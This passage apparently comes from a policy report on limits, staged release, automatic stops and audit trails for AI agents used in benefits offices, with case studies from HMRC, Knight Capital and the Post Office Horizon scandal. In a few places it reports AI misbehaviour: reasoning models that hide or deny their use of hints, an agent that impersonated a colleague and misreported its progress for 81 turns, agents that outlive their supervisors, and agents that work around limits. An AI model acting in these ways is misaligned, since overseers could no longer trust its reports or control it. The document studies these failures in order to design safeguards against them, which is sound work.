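The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC should keep trying new ways to tackle fraud and error and "should not be deterred by this experience", as long as it manages the risks. HMRC has a reasonable case for continuing. It loses about £270 million a year to child benefit fraud and error, and it argues that the alternative is to make all claimants confirm their eligibility regularly, which would burden millions of families.

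HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week. A separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff phoned and texted claimants to find out whether they understood the process. Claimants now have at least a month to respond while payments continue, and HMRC suspends payments only if they don't reply. They then have another month before HMRC decides.

Staff do the payroll check before opening an enquiry. The matching includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys, and HMRC excludes people in Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland and cases where the child was born after the absence. Claimants send two kinds of evidence instead of four, and have been able to send it online since April.

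By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650, and almost half of the closed cases were ineligible. Marks compares this favourably with the 39% in the first rollout. But the first rollout's total includes 5,327 people whom the payroll check cleared after their payments had stopped, and HMRC now removes such people before it opens an enquiry. Without them, the figure would be about 51%, so the restart has not yet shown that it selects cases any better.

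The new figure could still change a lot, because HMRC has closed only about 16% of the cases. In the first rollout, the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% at the end of December to 41% two months later. If eligible people again settle their cases first, the ineligible share will rise this time too.

A low share of ineligible claimants also matters less than it did in 2025, because eligible people who reply in time no longer lose any payments. The wrongful action rate now depends on what share of the people whose payments HMRC suspends after a month without a reply are eligible, and Marks's letter does not include that figure.

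HMRC has also sped up again. It raised the limit to 100 enquiries a week in the second half of April, but at that pace it would have opened fewer than 2,000 by 27 July, so it must have gone well beyond 100 a week at some point. At the end of July it still had results for only about 650 cases. It has since ended the special checks and made the scheme part of its normal work.

HMRC now expects to save less than the £350 million it estimated for the first five years. To recover some of the difference, it is discussing with the Home Office whether to search a longer period of travel records. It says it would not open an enquiry if the absence came before the person's child benefit award.

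## Limits on volume, staged release and automatic stops

HMRC restarted its child benefit checks at 50 new enquiries a week. That was a *volume limit*, a cap on how many actions a system may take in a given period, and HMRC could keep to it by giving its staff less work. A large group of agents could use up a year's allowance in a day, so its limit has to be built into the software.

A common method is the *token bucket*. In the invented benefits office it might work like this:

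1. The bucket starts with 50 tokens, which is also the most it can hold.
2. Every day the software adds 10 tokens, unless the bucket is full.
3. An agent must take a token before it closes a claim.
4. If the bucket is empty, the closure waits and the claim stays open.

If the bucket holds *B* tokens and gains *r* a day, the agents can close at most *B* + *rt* claims in *t* days. Here the limit is 350 claims in 30 days.

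A slow error can continue under such a limit for years, because the allowance keeps renewing. Australia's unlawful cancellations came at only eight or nine a week. If the limit is instead a fixed ceiling on the total number of people affected, someone has to decide whether to raise it each time it is reached. If the Australian system had stopped after every 100 cancellations, the first stop would have come after about 12 weeks, and officials would have had nine occasions to ask whether the rule was still lawful, though they might have raised the ceiling each time without rereading the law.

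An office can also set a ceiling on money. It probably needs this as well as a ceiling on people, because thousands of small wrongful deductions could fit under the first and a few enormous debts could fit under the second. Both totals should include closures that agents have started but not finished.

### One limit for the whole fleet

Suppose the office limits each of its 1,000 agents to 10 closures a day. Together, the agents could still make 10,000 closures a day, which is more than the 9,920 the faulty definition would produce in total. Adding agents would also raise the total allowed, even if the limit per agent stayed the same.

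All the agents therefore have to share one bucket, and checking for a token and taking it must be a single step. If 1,000 agents check before any of them takes the last token, each will find it and close a claim.

The token bucket is best placed in the system that stops the payments, so that no closure can take effect without a token. If the limit were instead a prompt instruction to "close no more than 50 claims a week", each agent would keep its own count.

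This arrangement also helps when the office wants to shut the fleet down. Reid and colleagues describe "orphaned instances", agents that keep running after someone terminates their supervising agent. They also note that withdrawing a permission has to interrupt agents mid-task, since a check made only at the start would let them finish. If the payment system stops issuing tokens, an orphaned agent may carry on working, but it can't close anything.

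### How many cases to check first

In a *staged release*, an office starts with a few cases and adds more only after it knows the outcomes of the first ones. It has to decide how many cases are enough to learn from.

Let *q* be the true wrongful action rate. The chance that one randomly chosen case is sound is 1 − *q*, and the chance that *n* of them are all sound is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one wrongful action, this has to be 0.05 or less, which gives:

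*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*), rounded up

| True wrongful action rate | Cases to check |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

An office that checks 59 cases and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that the rate of wrongful closures is below 5%. The rate could still be 2%, which would mean about 200 in 9,920.

Stopping at the first mistake would also halt many fairly good systems. One with a wrongful action rate of 1% would fail a 59-case test 45% of the time. If the office instead checks 93 cases and allows one mistake, the 1% system fails only 24% of the time, while a system with a 5% rate still has a 5% chance of passing.

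The formula assumes that the office chooses cases at random from all those the system would act on. If the office starts with the cases it is surest about, the result is weak evidence about the others. The formula also assumes that the checkers' verdicts are correct. If they recognise only half of the wrongful actions, a true rate of 5% looks like 2.5%, and the office must check 119 cases instead of 59. Checkers who look only at the travel records would recognise none of the invented office's mistakes, however many cases they checked.

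Small groups need their own samples. A group that makes up 3.5% of cases, as people in Northern Ireland did in HMRC's first rollout, would supply about two of the 59, and there is a 12% chance that it would supply none. If 20% of the closures in that group were wrong, two checks would find a mistake only 36% of the time. The office needs to check 14 people from the group for a 95% chance of finding one. It would have to check about 400 cases chosen at random to expect 14 from the group, so sampling the group separately takes far fewer checks.

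The result applies only to the process the office tested. If the office then changes the letter, the staff or the period the travel records cover, as HMRC did between its pilot and its rollout, it should go back to the first stage.

### Waiting for the verdicts

A fleet that acts on 10,000 people a day, round the clock, reaches its first 59 cases in under nine minutes. But claimants need time to answer letters and find documents. If verdicts take 30 days, the fleet acts on 300,000 people before the first verdict arrives. If 5% of actions are wrongful, 15,000 of those people should not have faced any action, and the office could have discovered the problem from verdicts on the first 59 cases.

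Faster agents do not shorten this wait. Until the verdicts arrive, the office can reduce the exposure only by acting on fewer people. If it is willing to act on 600 people before the first verdict arrives, and verdicts take 30 days, it can act on 20 a day. It could also act on a first batch of 93 and then pause. It should wait for all 93 verdicts before resuming, because the cases that settle quickly can differ from the rest, as HMRC's did.

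In the invented office, about 74 of the first 93 closures would be wrong. The release would stop there, with about 74 people harmed instead of 7,920. The office could prevent even those 74 wrong closures by having its agents propose closures without carrying them out, while staff find out where the 93 people live. This kind of trial can't test whether claimants understand the letter or manage to reply in time, so the office would still need to run a small live stage afterward.

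### Trigger, scope and restart

An *automatic stop* halts a system when a measured warning sign passes a set level. The office has to decide in advance what sets it off, what it halts and how the system may start again. The invented office might write:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Proposed closures pass 3,000, or staff find two wrongful closures among 93, or a day's travel records arrive incomplete |
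| Scope | All closures that rely on travel records, including those waiting to take effect; payments, new claims and reopenings continue |
| Restart | An official outside the project accepts a written explanation of the cause, staff have reopened the wrongly closed claims, and the system returns to its first stage |

The trigger of 3,000 does not depend on any verdicts. If the office expected about 2,000 emigrants and its agents propose 9,920 closures, something is probably wrong with the definition, and the office can know this on the first day. It has to write down its expectation beforehand, or someone may take the higher figure as a sign of success. A trigger like this would have missed HMRC's error, because the proportion of matches there was about what the pilot had led officials to expect.

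Automatic stops should have a separate trigger for missing data because software often hides it. Pandey describes an unnamed system that relied on another service for people's profiles. When that service began to time out, the system filled the gaps with stored or default values, and wrong approvals rose for one group of requests. The logs recorded no failures, so a stop based on software errors would not have been triggered. The operators found the problem only by comparing the slow responses with changes in the decisions.

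A stop that is too narrow can leave the same fault running elsewhere, as Australia's first pause may have done when it missed 45 people. If closures pile up during a stop and all go through when it ends, some will be based on old information about people who have since come home. Agents should therefore recheck each waiting case.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012 after a faulty installation of its trading software, which followed fixed rules. The software's target was sound, but the case is still useful evidence about limits, because a limit on the number of actions applies whatever their cause.

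A settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, describes what happened (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. Until 2003, Knight used a function called Power Peg for some orders. A counter stopped Power Peg once the small orders had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program but left Power Peg on its servers and did not test it again.

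In 2012 Knight wrote new code to handle small investors' orders under a New York Stock Exchange scheme. The code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg, which Knight meant to delete. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work. Installing it in stages gave little protection because the scheme did not begin until 1 August, so the servers updated first had no real orders from it to handle.

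On 1 August, between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails with an error that read "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades.

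The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders. Knight ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion, counting shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in about a second.

Senior staff saw positions building up in the account when the market opened. But their monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from.

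Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system. They looked for the cause while the orders kept going out, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made the problem worse, because customers' orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. The technicians could have ended the unwanted trading without understanding its cause if they had disconnected the software first. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because one of its trading groups already had them for some strategies.

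### The rule that Knight broke

The SEC had adopted a rule in 2010 that required brokers to have such limits. Under the rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), a broker's controls must reject any order that would take a customer, or the whole firm, past a pre-set limit "in the aggregate", as well as orders that are too large or look like duplicates. The broker generally has to keep them under its direct and exclusive control and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

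The rule does not set the size of the limits. According to the legal news site Mondaq, 2014 guidance from SEC staff left the size to the broker's "reasonable business judgment".

Several of these requirements would suit a benefits office. The limit covers the whole firm, and an office's limit should likewise cover its whole fleet of agents. The broker holds the controls itself, and an office should also be able to stop its agents without asking the supplier. A named senior person must answer for the controls, but nobody did so for HMRC's rollout.

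But most of the rule had applied to Knight for about a year when the accident happened. In its first assessment, Knight mainly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. After one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data in October 2011 and lost nearly $7.5 million, Knight corrected only the system involved. The firm later paid $12 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

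A broker can see its positions within seconds or minutes, while a benefits office may need weeks to learn that a closure was wrong. The office can set the kind of limit Knight lacked, but it also has to fund checks on whether the closures within that limit are right.

### What guidance for agents recommends

Singapore has published some of the most detailed official guidance on agents. Its digital ministry, MDDI, announced the first version in January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The guidance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

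The current version of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Infocomm Media Development Authority, 2026) warns that agents can act too quickly for anyone to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm. People who must approve agents' work continuously may also tire of the alerts or come to trust the system too much.

The framework recommends limits that software enforces over limits written in a prompt. It calls for a way to take malfunctioning agents offline and for human approval of irreversible actions such as payments. Monitoring software should raise an alert when, for example, an agent uses the same tool too many times in a set period. For serious alerts, the framework suggests halting the agent until a person has looked at the case. It also recommends a new review when the organisation changes the model or tools, or when regulations change.

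One of its case studies describes a spending ceiling at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong that uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources declares the most the agent may transfer in total, set at the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those terms. A benefits office could use a similar ceiling because it knows roughly what a normal month costs. The ceiling would catch a payment run that went out twice, but it would not catch payments to the wrong person if the total stayed within the limit.

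IMDA suggests starting a gradual release with experienced users, safer tools or lower-risk systems. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital services, did this with AI coding assistants from October 2025. It began with its own employees on less sensitive systems and did not let the assistants connect to outside tools. It is now extending them to other agencies.

Starting with the safest cases reduces the harm from early mistakes but breaks the assumption of random sampling. An agent that does well with trained staff and simple files may still do badly with the rest. IMDA's advice on gradual release doesn't specify how many cases or what error rate would justify the next step, so an office would have to set these thresholds itself.

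Reid and colleagues recommend checking what one agent passes to the next, either with fixed rules about format and range or with a separate model that flags implausible results. They also suggest saving the agents' state during long tasks so that operators can cancel the work and return to an earlier point. This restores the agents' state, but it does not undo the harm to a claimant who could not pay rent because a payment was stopped. For adverse actions like this, a waiting period between the agent's decision and the moment the payment stops would be more useful.

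There is less evidence on how well these controls work. The case studies from Terminal 3 and GovTech describe the controls but do not report how many mistakes they prevented. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025), a book chapter on agent reliability, still lists automatic halts and the return to an earlier safe state among the open research problems. The main evidence for limits therefore comes from older systems such as Knight's and HMRC's, where a missing or late limit plainly made the harm worse. An office can't infer from those cases how well a particular limit would work on its own agents.

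### Why test scores cannot replace a first stage

An office might hope to skip the first stage by choosing an agent that has done well on a *benchmark*, a standard set of tasks with a method of scoring. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, used a language model, with experts validating the method, to examine 1,304 papers on benchmarks for agents. They looked for six features that a public body would need:

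- tasks that depend on one another, as the steps of a real process do
- tasks that resemble real work
- tasks from the public sector, or under the same legal demands
- a measure of overall performance
- the cost of running the agent
- a comparison of results for different groups of people

No benchmark had all six. Few covered public-sector work, and few reported enough beyond overall performance. Rystrøm and colleagues suspect that designers go by technical convenience and whatever data they can get.

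The first feature matters because much of the harm occurs outside the decision. Rystrøm and colleagues note that studies of Michigan's MiDAS and of the Dutch benefits scandal often criticise too much emphasis on the decision and too little on the steps before and after it. An agent could score perfectly at deciding cases from complete files even if its office sends letters to old addresses. Comparing groups, like using separate samples, matters because a high average can hide a group of 3.5% that the agent treats badly.

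Pandey adds that existing benchmarks test agents in single sessions where every tool works. An office runs its system for years, during which data services fail and the law changes.

Even a benchmark with all six features could not tell the invented office that its definition of "moved away" differs from the law.

A test that Google ran with Singaporean government agencies was closer to an office's real work. In one part, agents helped people apply for social assistance by operating a computer as a person would. According to IMDA, the agents often included personal details that the application did not need. In their recorded reasoning, they sometimes judged the details relevant or assumed they had to include everything they had received. The test provides little evidence about closing claims, because the agents were helping people apply, but an office could run a similar test on its own forms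 and old files.

### What limits cost

Limits delay correct decisions along with wrong ones. Suppose the invented office pays £100 a week and waits 30 days for its first verdicts. In that time it pays about £860,000 to the 2,000 people who have emigrated, and it may not get the money back. With the faulty definition, the wait protects nearly 7,920 people, at a cost of about £110 each. If the definition were sound and only 1% of closures were wrong, the same wait would protect about 20 people, at a cost of £43,000 each. The office can't know beforehand whether its definition is sound, and it finds out by waiting for the verdicts. Once it has good results from a large enough sample, it has much less reason to delay closures.

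People under pressure can also get round a threshold. If the limit covers only closures, a manager might have the agents suspend payments instead. If complaints trigger the stop, staff might record them as enquiries. An agent rewarded for resolving cases might find similar workarounds unprompted, so the limit should cover every step that costs a claimant money, whatever it is called. An office can also set its limit so high that it never takes effect. The SEC relies on business judgement, which leaves brokers some room to do the same.

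Stopping a payment system can do more damage than the fault. If an office handles 5,000 new claims a day and an automatic stop freezes everything for ten working days, 50,000 people wait for a decision, many of them without other income. Staff may not be able to take over, because people can forget how to do a job by hand once agents do it, as IMDA warns. Halting renewals can also be an adverse action, because it cuts off people whose awards end on a fixed date unless the office renews them.

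Limits should restrict adverse actions much more tightly than favourable ones. Closures, suspensions and debt notices need a low limit on how many can be carried out in quick succession, a cap on the total, and an automatic stop that triggers easily. Approvals, payments and reopenings need only a high cap, mainly to catch a system that pays the same people twice or pays far more than usual.

Wrong payments cost public money, and an honest claimant may later have to repay them. But an office can usually correct an overpayment over several months, while someone who loses their income may miss the rent within weeks. For the same reason, if the software that counts the tokens breaks down, closures should wait and payments should go out.

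## Audit trails that let an error be found and undone

An automatic stop prevents new wrongful suspensions, but the people whose payments the agents have already stopped still have no income. To repay them, the office must first identify them. It needs an *audit trail*, a record from which an outsider can reconstruct what the system did to whom, when, on what data and under which version of the target. The trail should also show which agent acted and on whose authority, and it must contain enough evidence to work out what would have happened under the correct target.

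After its child benefit checks, HMRC could not even say how many people had received the 14-page letter.

### A record of one suspended payment

Take the mother who went abroad in August and came home on a ferry that sends no passenger list. Suppose the invented office's agents suspend payments before they close claims. The record of her suspension might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
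| Record number | S-04417 |
| Person | Claimant 88213 |
| Action | Payment of £100 a week suspended from 14 September |
| Target | "Moved away", version 3, with its full text |
| Legal basis | The section that sets the residence test, as worded on 14 September |
| Approved by | Head of compliance, 1 September; no legal review |
| Data used | Travel records received on 13 September: left on 3 August, no return found |
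| Other evidence on file | School letter of 7 September, not opened |
| Agent | Copy 417, with the versions of its model, prompt and tools |
| Authority | Head of compliance, then the fleet's supervising agent, then copy 417 |
| Notice | Letter version 2, posted on 14 September to the address on file |
| Outcome | Blank until someone establishes where she lives |

The office has to save a copy of the travel data, not just a link to the live database. If the ferry company sends its list in November, anyone who follows the link after that will see a return in August and wonder how the agent missed it.

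In October a lawyer notices that version 3 conflicts with the law. The office can then repair the damage in four steps:

1. Staff search the trail for every adverse action under version 3 and find 9,920 people. If version 2 used the same definition, they search for that too.
2. They write a corrected rule that asks where the claimant's home is. Travel records alone can't answer this, so the rule also uses letters, wage records and other evidence saved at the time.
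3. They rerun the 9,920 cases under the corrected rule, without letting the agents change any payments.
4. They calculate each refund from the dates in the record. The mother's payment resumes on 26 October, so she is owed six weeks, or £600.

The rerun might divide the cases like this:

| Result | People | What the office does |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a home in the country | 6,500 | Resumes payments and sends refunds |
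| Evidence of a home abroad | 1,600 | Makes a new decision under the correct test |
| No clear evidence | 1,820 | Resumes payments while staff contact them |

If everyone in the first group missed the same six weeks, the refunds come to £3.9 million. If the other two groups are right, 1,420 of the 1,820 unclear cases are also people at home. They would not get refunds if the office paid only those it could calculate automatically.

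A refund run can also go wrong, because an agent restored to an earlier state may repeat actions it had already completed, including payments, as Wang and colleagues note. Ordinary software avoids this by giving each request a fixed code and rejecting duplicates. But an agent writes its request afresh each time, so a code derived from the wording may not match. The office could attach the original record number to every refund and have the payment system reject a second refund for the same record, such as S-04417.

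### A log with no errors in it

Someone has to notice that version 3 is wrong before any of this can happen. They can't tell from the log, because all 9,920 entries record agents doing as instructed.

The audit trail therefore has to include the target itself, the person who approved it and the law it is meant to implement. An auditor could then compare the definition of "moved away" with the residence test and find the difference in an afternoon. The entry "no legal review" would give the auditor good reason to check that definition first.

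The trail also needs to include outcomes, such as a letter returned unopened or a payment restored by a tribunal. These usually arrive weeks later and from other parts of the office. If staff establish where 60 of the claimants live and find that 48 of them are at home, the definition clearly has a serious problem, even if the log is in order.

The audit trail should also keep the evidence behind each stated reason. In the US student terminations, a reason chosen from a drop-down list came to look like a finding. A better record would have shown the police match, marked "dismissed", next to the chosen reason.

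### Showing that nobody has altered the log

An office that faces lawsuits or bad headlines has a motive to tidy its records. A *hash chain* makes later changes visible. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of text, and changing one character of the text gives a completely different code. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, builds its log this way:

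1. Each new entry gets the next number in sequence.
2. The software copies in the hash of the previous entry.
3. It calculates the new entry's own hash from that previous hash, the number and the contents.
4. To check the log, the software recalculates every hash from the beginning and reports the first that does not match.

Suppose a manager changes "no legal review" to "legal review completed" in entry 500. The entry's contents no longer match its hash. If the manager recalculates that hash, it no longer matches the copy in entry 501, so they have to rewrite every later entry too.

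Somebody with full control of the database could rewrite entries and recalculate the hashes to match, so the office must regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as the national auditor. If it does so every evening, a manager can still rewrite today's entries, but changing yesterday's would produce a hash that differs from the auditor's copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log kept within the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator, even if nobody can delete entries from it.

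A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28.

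A benefits office already has a record of suspensions outside the agents' log, because its payment system has to stop each payment. If that system stopped 9,920 payments and the agents' log contains 9,900 suspensions, 20 are missing from the log. The comparison works best if separate teams run the two systems.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* also explains that one authenticated log entry can show that an agent exceeded its permissions, given a complete list of what it was allowed to do. Showing that no agent ever did so is harder because it requires independent records that would have captured any such action.

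Even a complete and unaltered log may contain false statements. "No return journey" would stay in the mother's file with a perfectly valid hash.

### Which agent, and with whose authority

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving individual running copies of an AI system their own identifiers. Someone dealing with an agent could use its identifier to look up who runs it and whether it has been involved in incidents. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues added ways to tie an agent's actions to a legally responsible person or organisation, and to reverse them.

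When a fleet of identical copies makes an error, recording which version was running matters more than recording which copy acted. Copy 417 made the same mistake as the other 999, so retiring it would achieve nothing. In a team of agents with different tasks, the office needs to know which agent found the departure, which one stopped the payment and what each had received from the others.

An audit trail also needs to show who authorised each action. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes a digital credential for the user, another for the agent, and a third that records what the user allows the agent to do. In the benefits team, the head of compliance might allow the planner agent to suspend payments under version 3. The planner could then give two worker agents read-only access to travel records and allow another to suspend payments for people on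 an approved list. If that worker suspended a payment to someone who was not on the list, the chain of permissions would show that it had exceeded its authority.

The chain would not have exposed the mother's suspension as an error, because everyone in it had the authority they needed. But it would lead an investigator to the head of compliance, who approved the definition. Otherwise, the office might blame the agent that carried out the suspension.

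Public bodies can't yet buy all of this ready-made. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed standards for agent identity among the missing pieces that other controls depend on.

Identifying the agent responsible for an error can be difficult even with a full transcript. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system and found that in 26 of them, a content filter at the model's supplier had crashed the managing agent. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human labelers had earlier blamed most of these failures on one of the other agents. An audit trail should therefore record which piece of software produced each output, and when a supplier's service fails.

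### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

An agent's written reasons may not describe what caused its decision, although they would be easy to read and an office might ask for them to save effort.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Walden (2026) found in *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* that models could deny using such hints even when asked directly about unusual content in the prompt.

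These experiments use artificial hints and quiz questions, so the percentages are weak evidence about benefit claims. But an agent can also give a false account of ordinary work. Wang et al. describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some files. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Someone reading only its reports would have blamed Alex, but the record of its actions showed the renamed account and the wrong recipient.

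The office can investigate what caused a decision by rerunning the case with one thing changed. Suppose it suspects that foreign surnames make agents more likely to suspend payments. Because a language model's output varies between runs, the office runs a claimant's file 20 times with the original surname and 20 times with a common local one. If the agent suspends the payment 18 times with the original surname and six times with the local one, the surname is affecting the decision, even if the agent recorded a different reason.

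Rerunning a decision to test it requires the exact model, prompt and data from the day it was made. Suppliers retire old models, so the contract should require the supplier to keep the model available, or the office should run the tests before the model is retired. The model's written reasons are worth saving as leads, but the record should label them as the model's output and keep them apart from the evidence.

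### The Post Office's Horizon records

The British Post Office had detailed records of what its Horizon accounting system did, yet people went to prison because of errors in that system. The cause was faulty software rather than a mis-specified target, because Horizon was supposed to keep accurate branch accounts and didn't. But the case shows that detailed records don't protect people from a system's errors when the institution holds the records and the people it accuses cannot get at them.

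Around 1999, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most Post Office branches, and the Post Office required them to make good any shortfall. Some shortfalls came from bugs in Horizon. In one case, a screen froze while a branch was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The user pressed the key again, Horizon recorded the delivery four times, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

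In *Bates v Post Office*, decided in December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could cause apparent shortfalls and had done so many times. He called the original version "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing, and that some of these could look like the subpostmaster's own. The Post Office had denied for years that this remote access was possible.

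Fujitsu kept an archive of individual transactions, which was the best record of what had happened in each branch, and a log of known errors. The Post Office first disclosed error records in 2018, during the *Bates* litigation, long after most of the prosecutions. Subpostmasters could see a shortfall on their screens but had no way to trace it.

The first volume of the final report from the public inquiry into the Post Office scandal, published in July 2025, found that Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors, but that the organisation kept treating the system's data as accurate. It also reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

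A rule of evidence made the accounts harder to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement on the Law Commission's advice. Courts now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it may not have been, as the Ministry of Justice explains in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Once a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer worked, but a subpostmaster without the error log had little evidence to produce.

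Between January and April 2025, the ministry asked for views on changing the presumption. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed abolishing it by statute but withdrew the amendment after the minister offered to act through court rules instead. During the debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister on practice abroad, including in France, where digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could challenge a system they had no proper access to.

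On 1 May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the criminal courts' rules, approved a draft for ministers to discuss with those peers. The draft concerns compliance with existing law on computer records and hearsay, and would not abolish the presumption. According to the committee's *1 May 2026 minutes*, members also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of making prosecutors prove in every case that a computer had worked. This objection is serious because many prosecutions, such as those for driving offences, rely on computer evidence. The committee's next rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October. They did not change the hearsay rules, and the presumption remains in force.

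Changing the presumption that computers work correctly might not be the most useful reform. *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* (2024) argues that proper disclosure of evidence could have prevented the injustices even with the presumption in place. This fits *Bates*, where the error records were central to the judge's findings. But defendants can only ask for documents they know about, so a duty to disclose has to cover the existence of error logs.

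The mother in the invented office needed to see the definition of "moved away". Neither reform would have helped her much, because the office's computers were working correctly and she could have proved nothing by challenging them.

Some Horizon-era cases remain open. The UK's benefits department, DWP, prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support, and in July 2026 critics accused it of being slow to review the cases, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). Cases from Capture, the system before Horizon, are even harder to reconstruct. Lord Beamish told the same debate that the Post Office had at first said it held no information on Capture, and that campaigners had to piece the details together.

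### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Alongside duties such as human oversight, the Act requires three things of the logs:

- The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (Article 12).
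- The provider, which develops the system, must keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months (Article 19).
- The deployer, here the benefits office, must do the same with the logs it controls (Article 26).

Other EU or national law can set a different period. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments, passed that year, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

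Six months is short compared with the time errors take to surface. In Australia, the first unlawful cancellations happened about 17 months before anyone with authority learned of the problem. An office that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum would have deleted the evidence for most of the early cases.

The Act is also vague about what a benefits log should contain. It lists specific fields for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, but for other high-risk systems it requires only that logs record events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring how the system operates. An office could plausibly comply without recording who approved the target or what later happened to the claimant.

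Many of the older systems would probably fall outside these rules. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, as Robodebt's averaging did. An office that wants to be able to undo its mistakes should keep the same trail whichever kind of system it uses.

### Privacy, storage and access

Storage is the smallest expense in keeping an audit trail. If an agent reads and writes one megabyte of text for each of 200,000 claims, the trail takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Documents and scans would add to this, but the office has to keep many of those anyway.

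Privacy is a more serious problem because the trail gathers each person's journeys, letters and perhaps medical details in one place, where a thief or a curious employee could read them. The office can reduce the risk by encrypting the evidence, letting most staff see only the action and its date, and logging each time someone opens a file.

A person's right to have data erased seems to conflict with a log that nobody can alter. *aiAuthZ* handles this by keeping the evidence encrypted and calculating the chain from a hash of it. When the retention period ends, the software clears the evidence and records the deletion as a new entry. The chain still checks out, and the fact and outcome of each decision remain. (A hash of something short, such as a date of birth, gives little protection, because anyone can calculate the hash of every possible date. Adding a secret random value before hashing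 prevents this.)

But the office can't rerun the case once the evidence is gone. It would still know that it suspended the mother's payment on 14 September, but she would have to prove where she was living, as DEWR asked some claimants to do up to three years after the event. The office should therefore keep the evidence for at least as long as its past errors took to surface, and stop deleting it as soon as anyone questions the target.

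The Post Office requested data in Horizon's transaction archive from Fujitsu, under a contract that limited the number of requests each year. A benefits office should hold its own trail, so that it can search all 9,920 cases without asking its supplier. An outside auditor should be able to run the same search, and each claimant should be able to see their own record, including the text of the target. Publishing that text can help people evade the checks, which is a fair reason to withhold a fraud score's exact thresholds. The office should still disclose its definition of residence, because claimants are entitled to know the legal test they have to meet.

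## Notice, human review and appeal

The mother in the invented office knows something is wrong as soon as her payment stops, because she has not moved away. The office finds out only if she gets the letter, understands it, replies in time and reaches someone who can both correct her case and change the definition of "moved away". These steps account for much of the detection delay. In Michigan, lawyers noticed a surge of appeals while the agency was calling its system a success.

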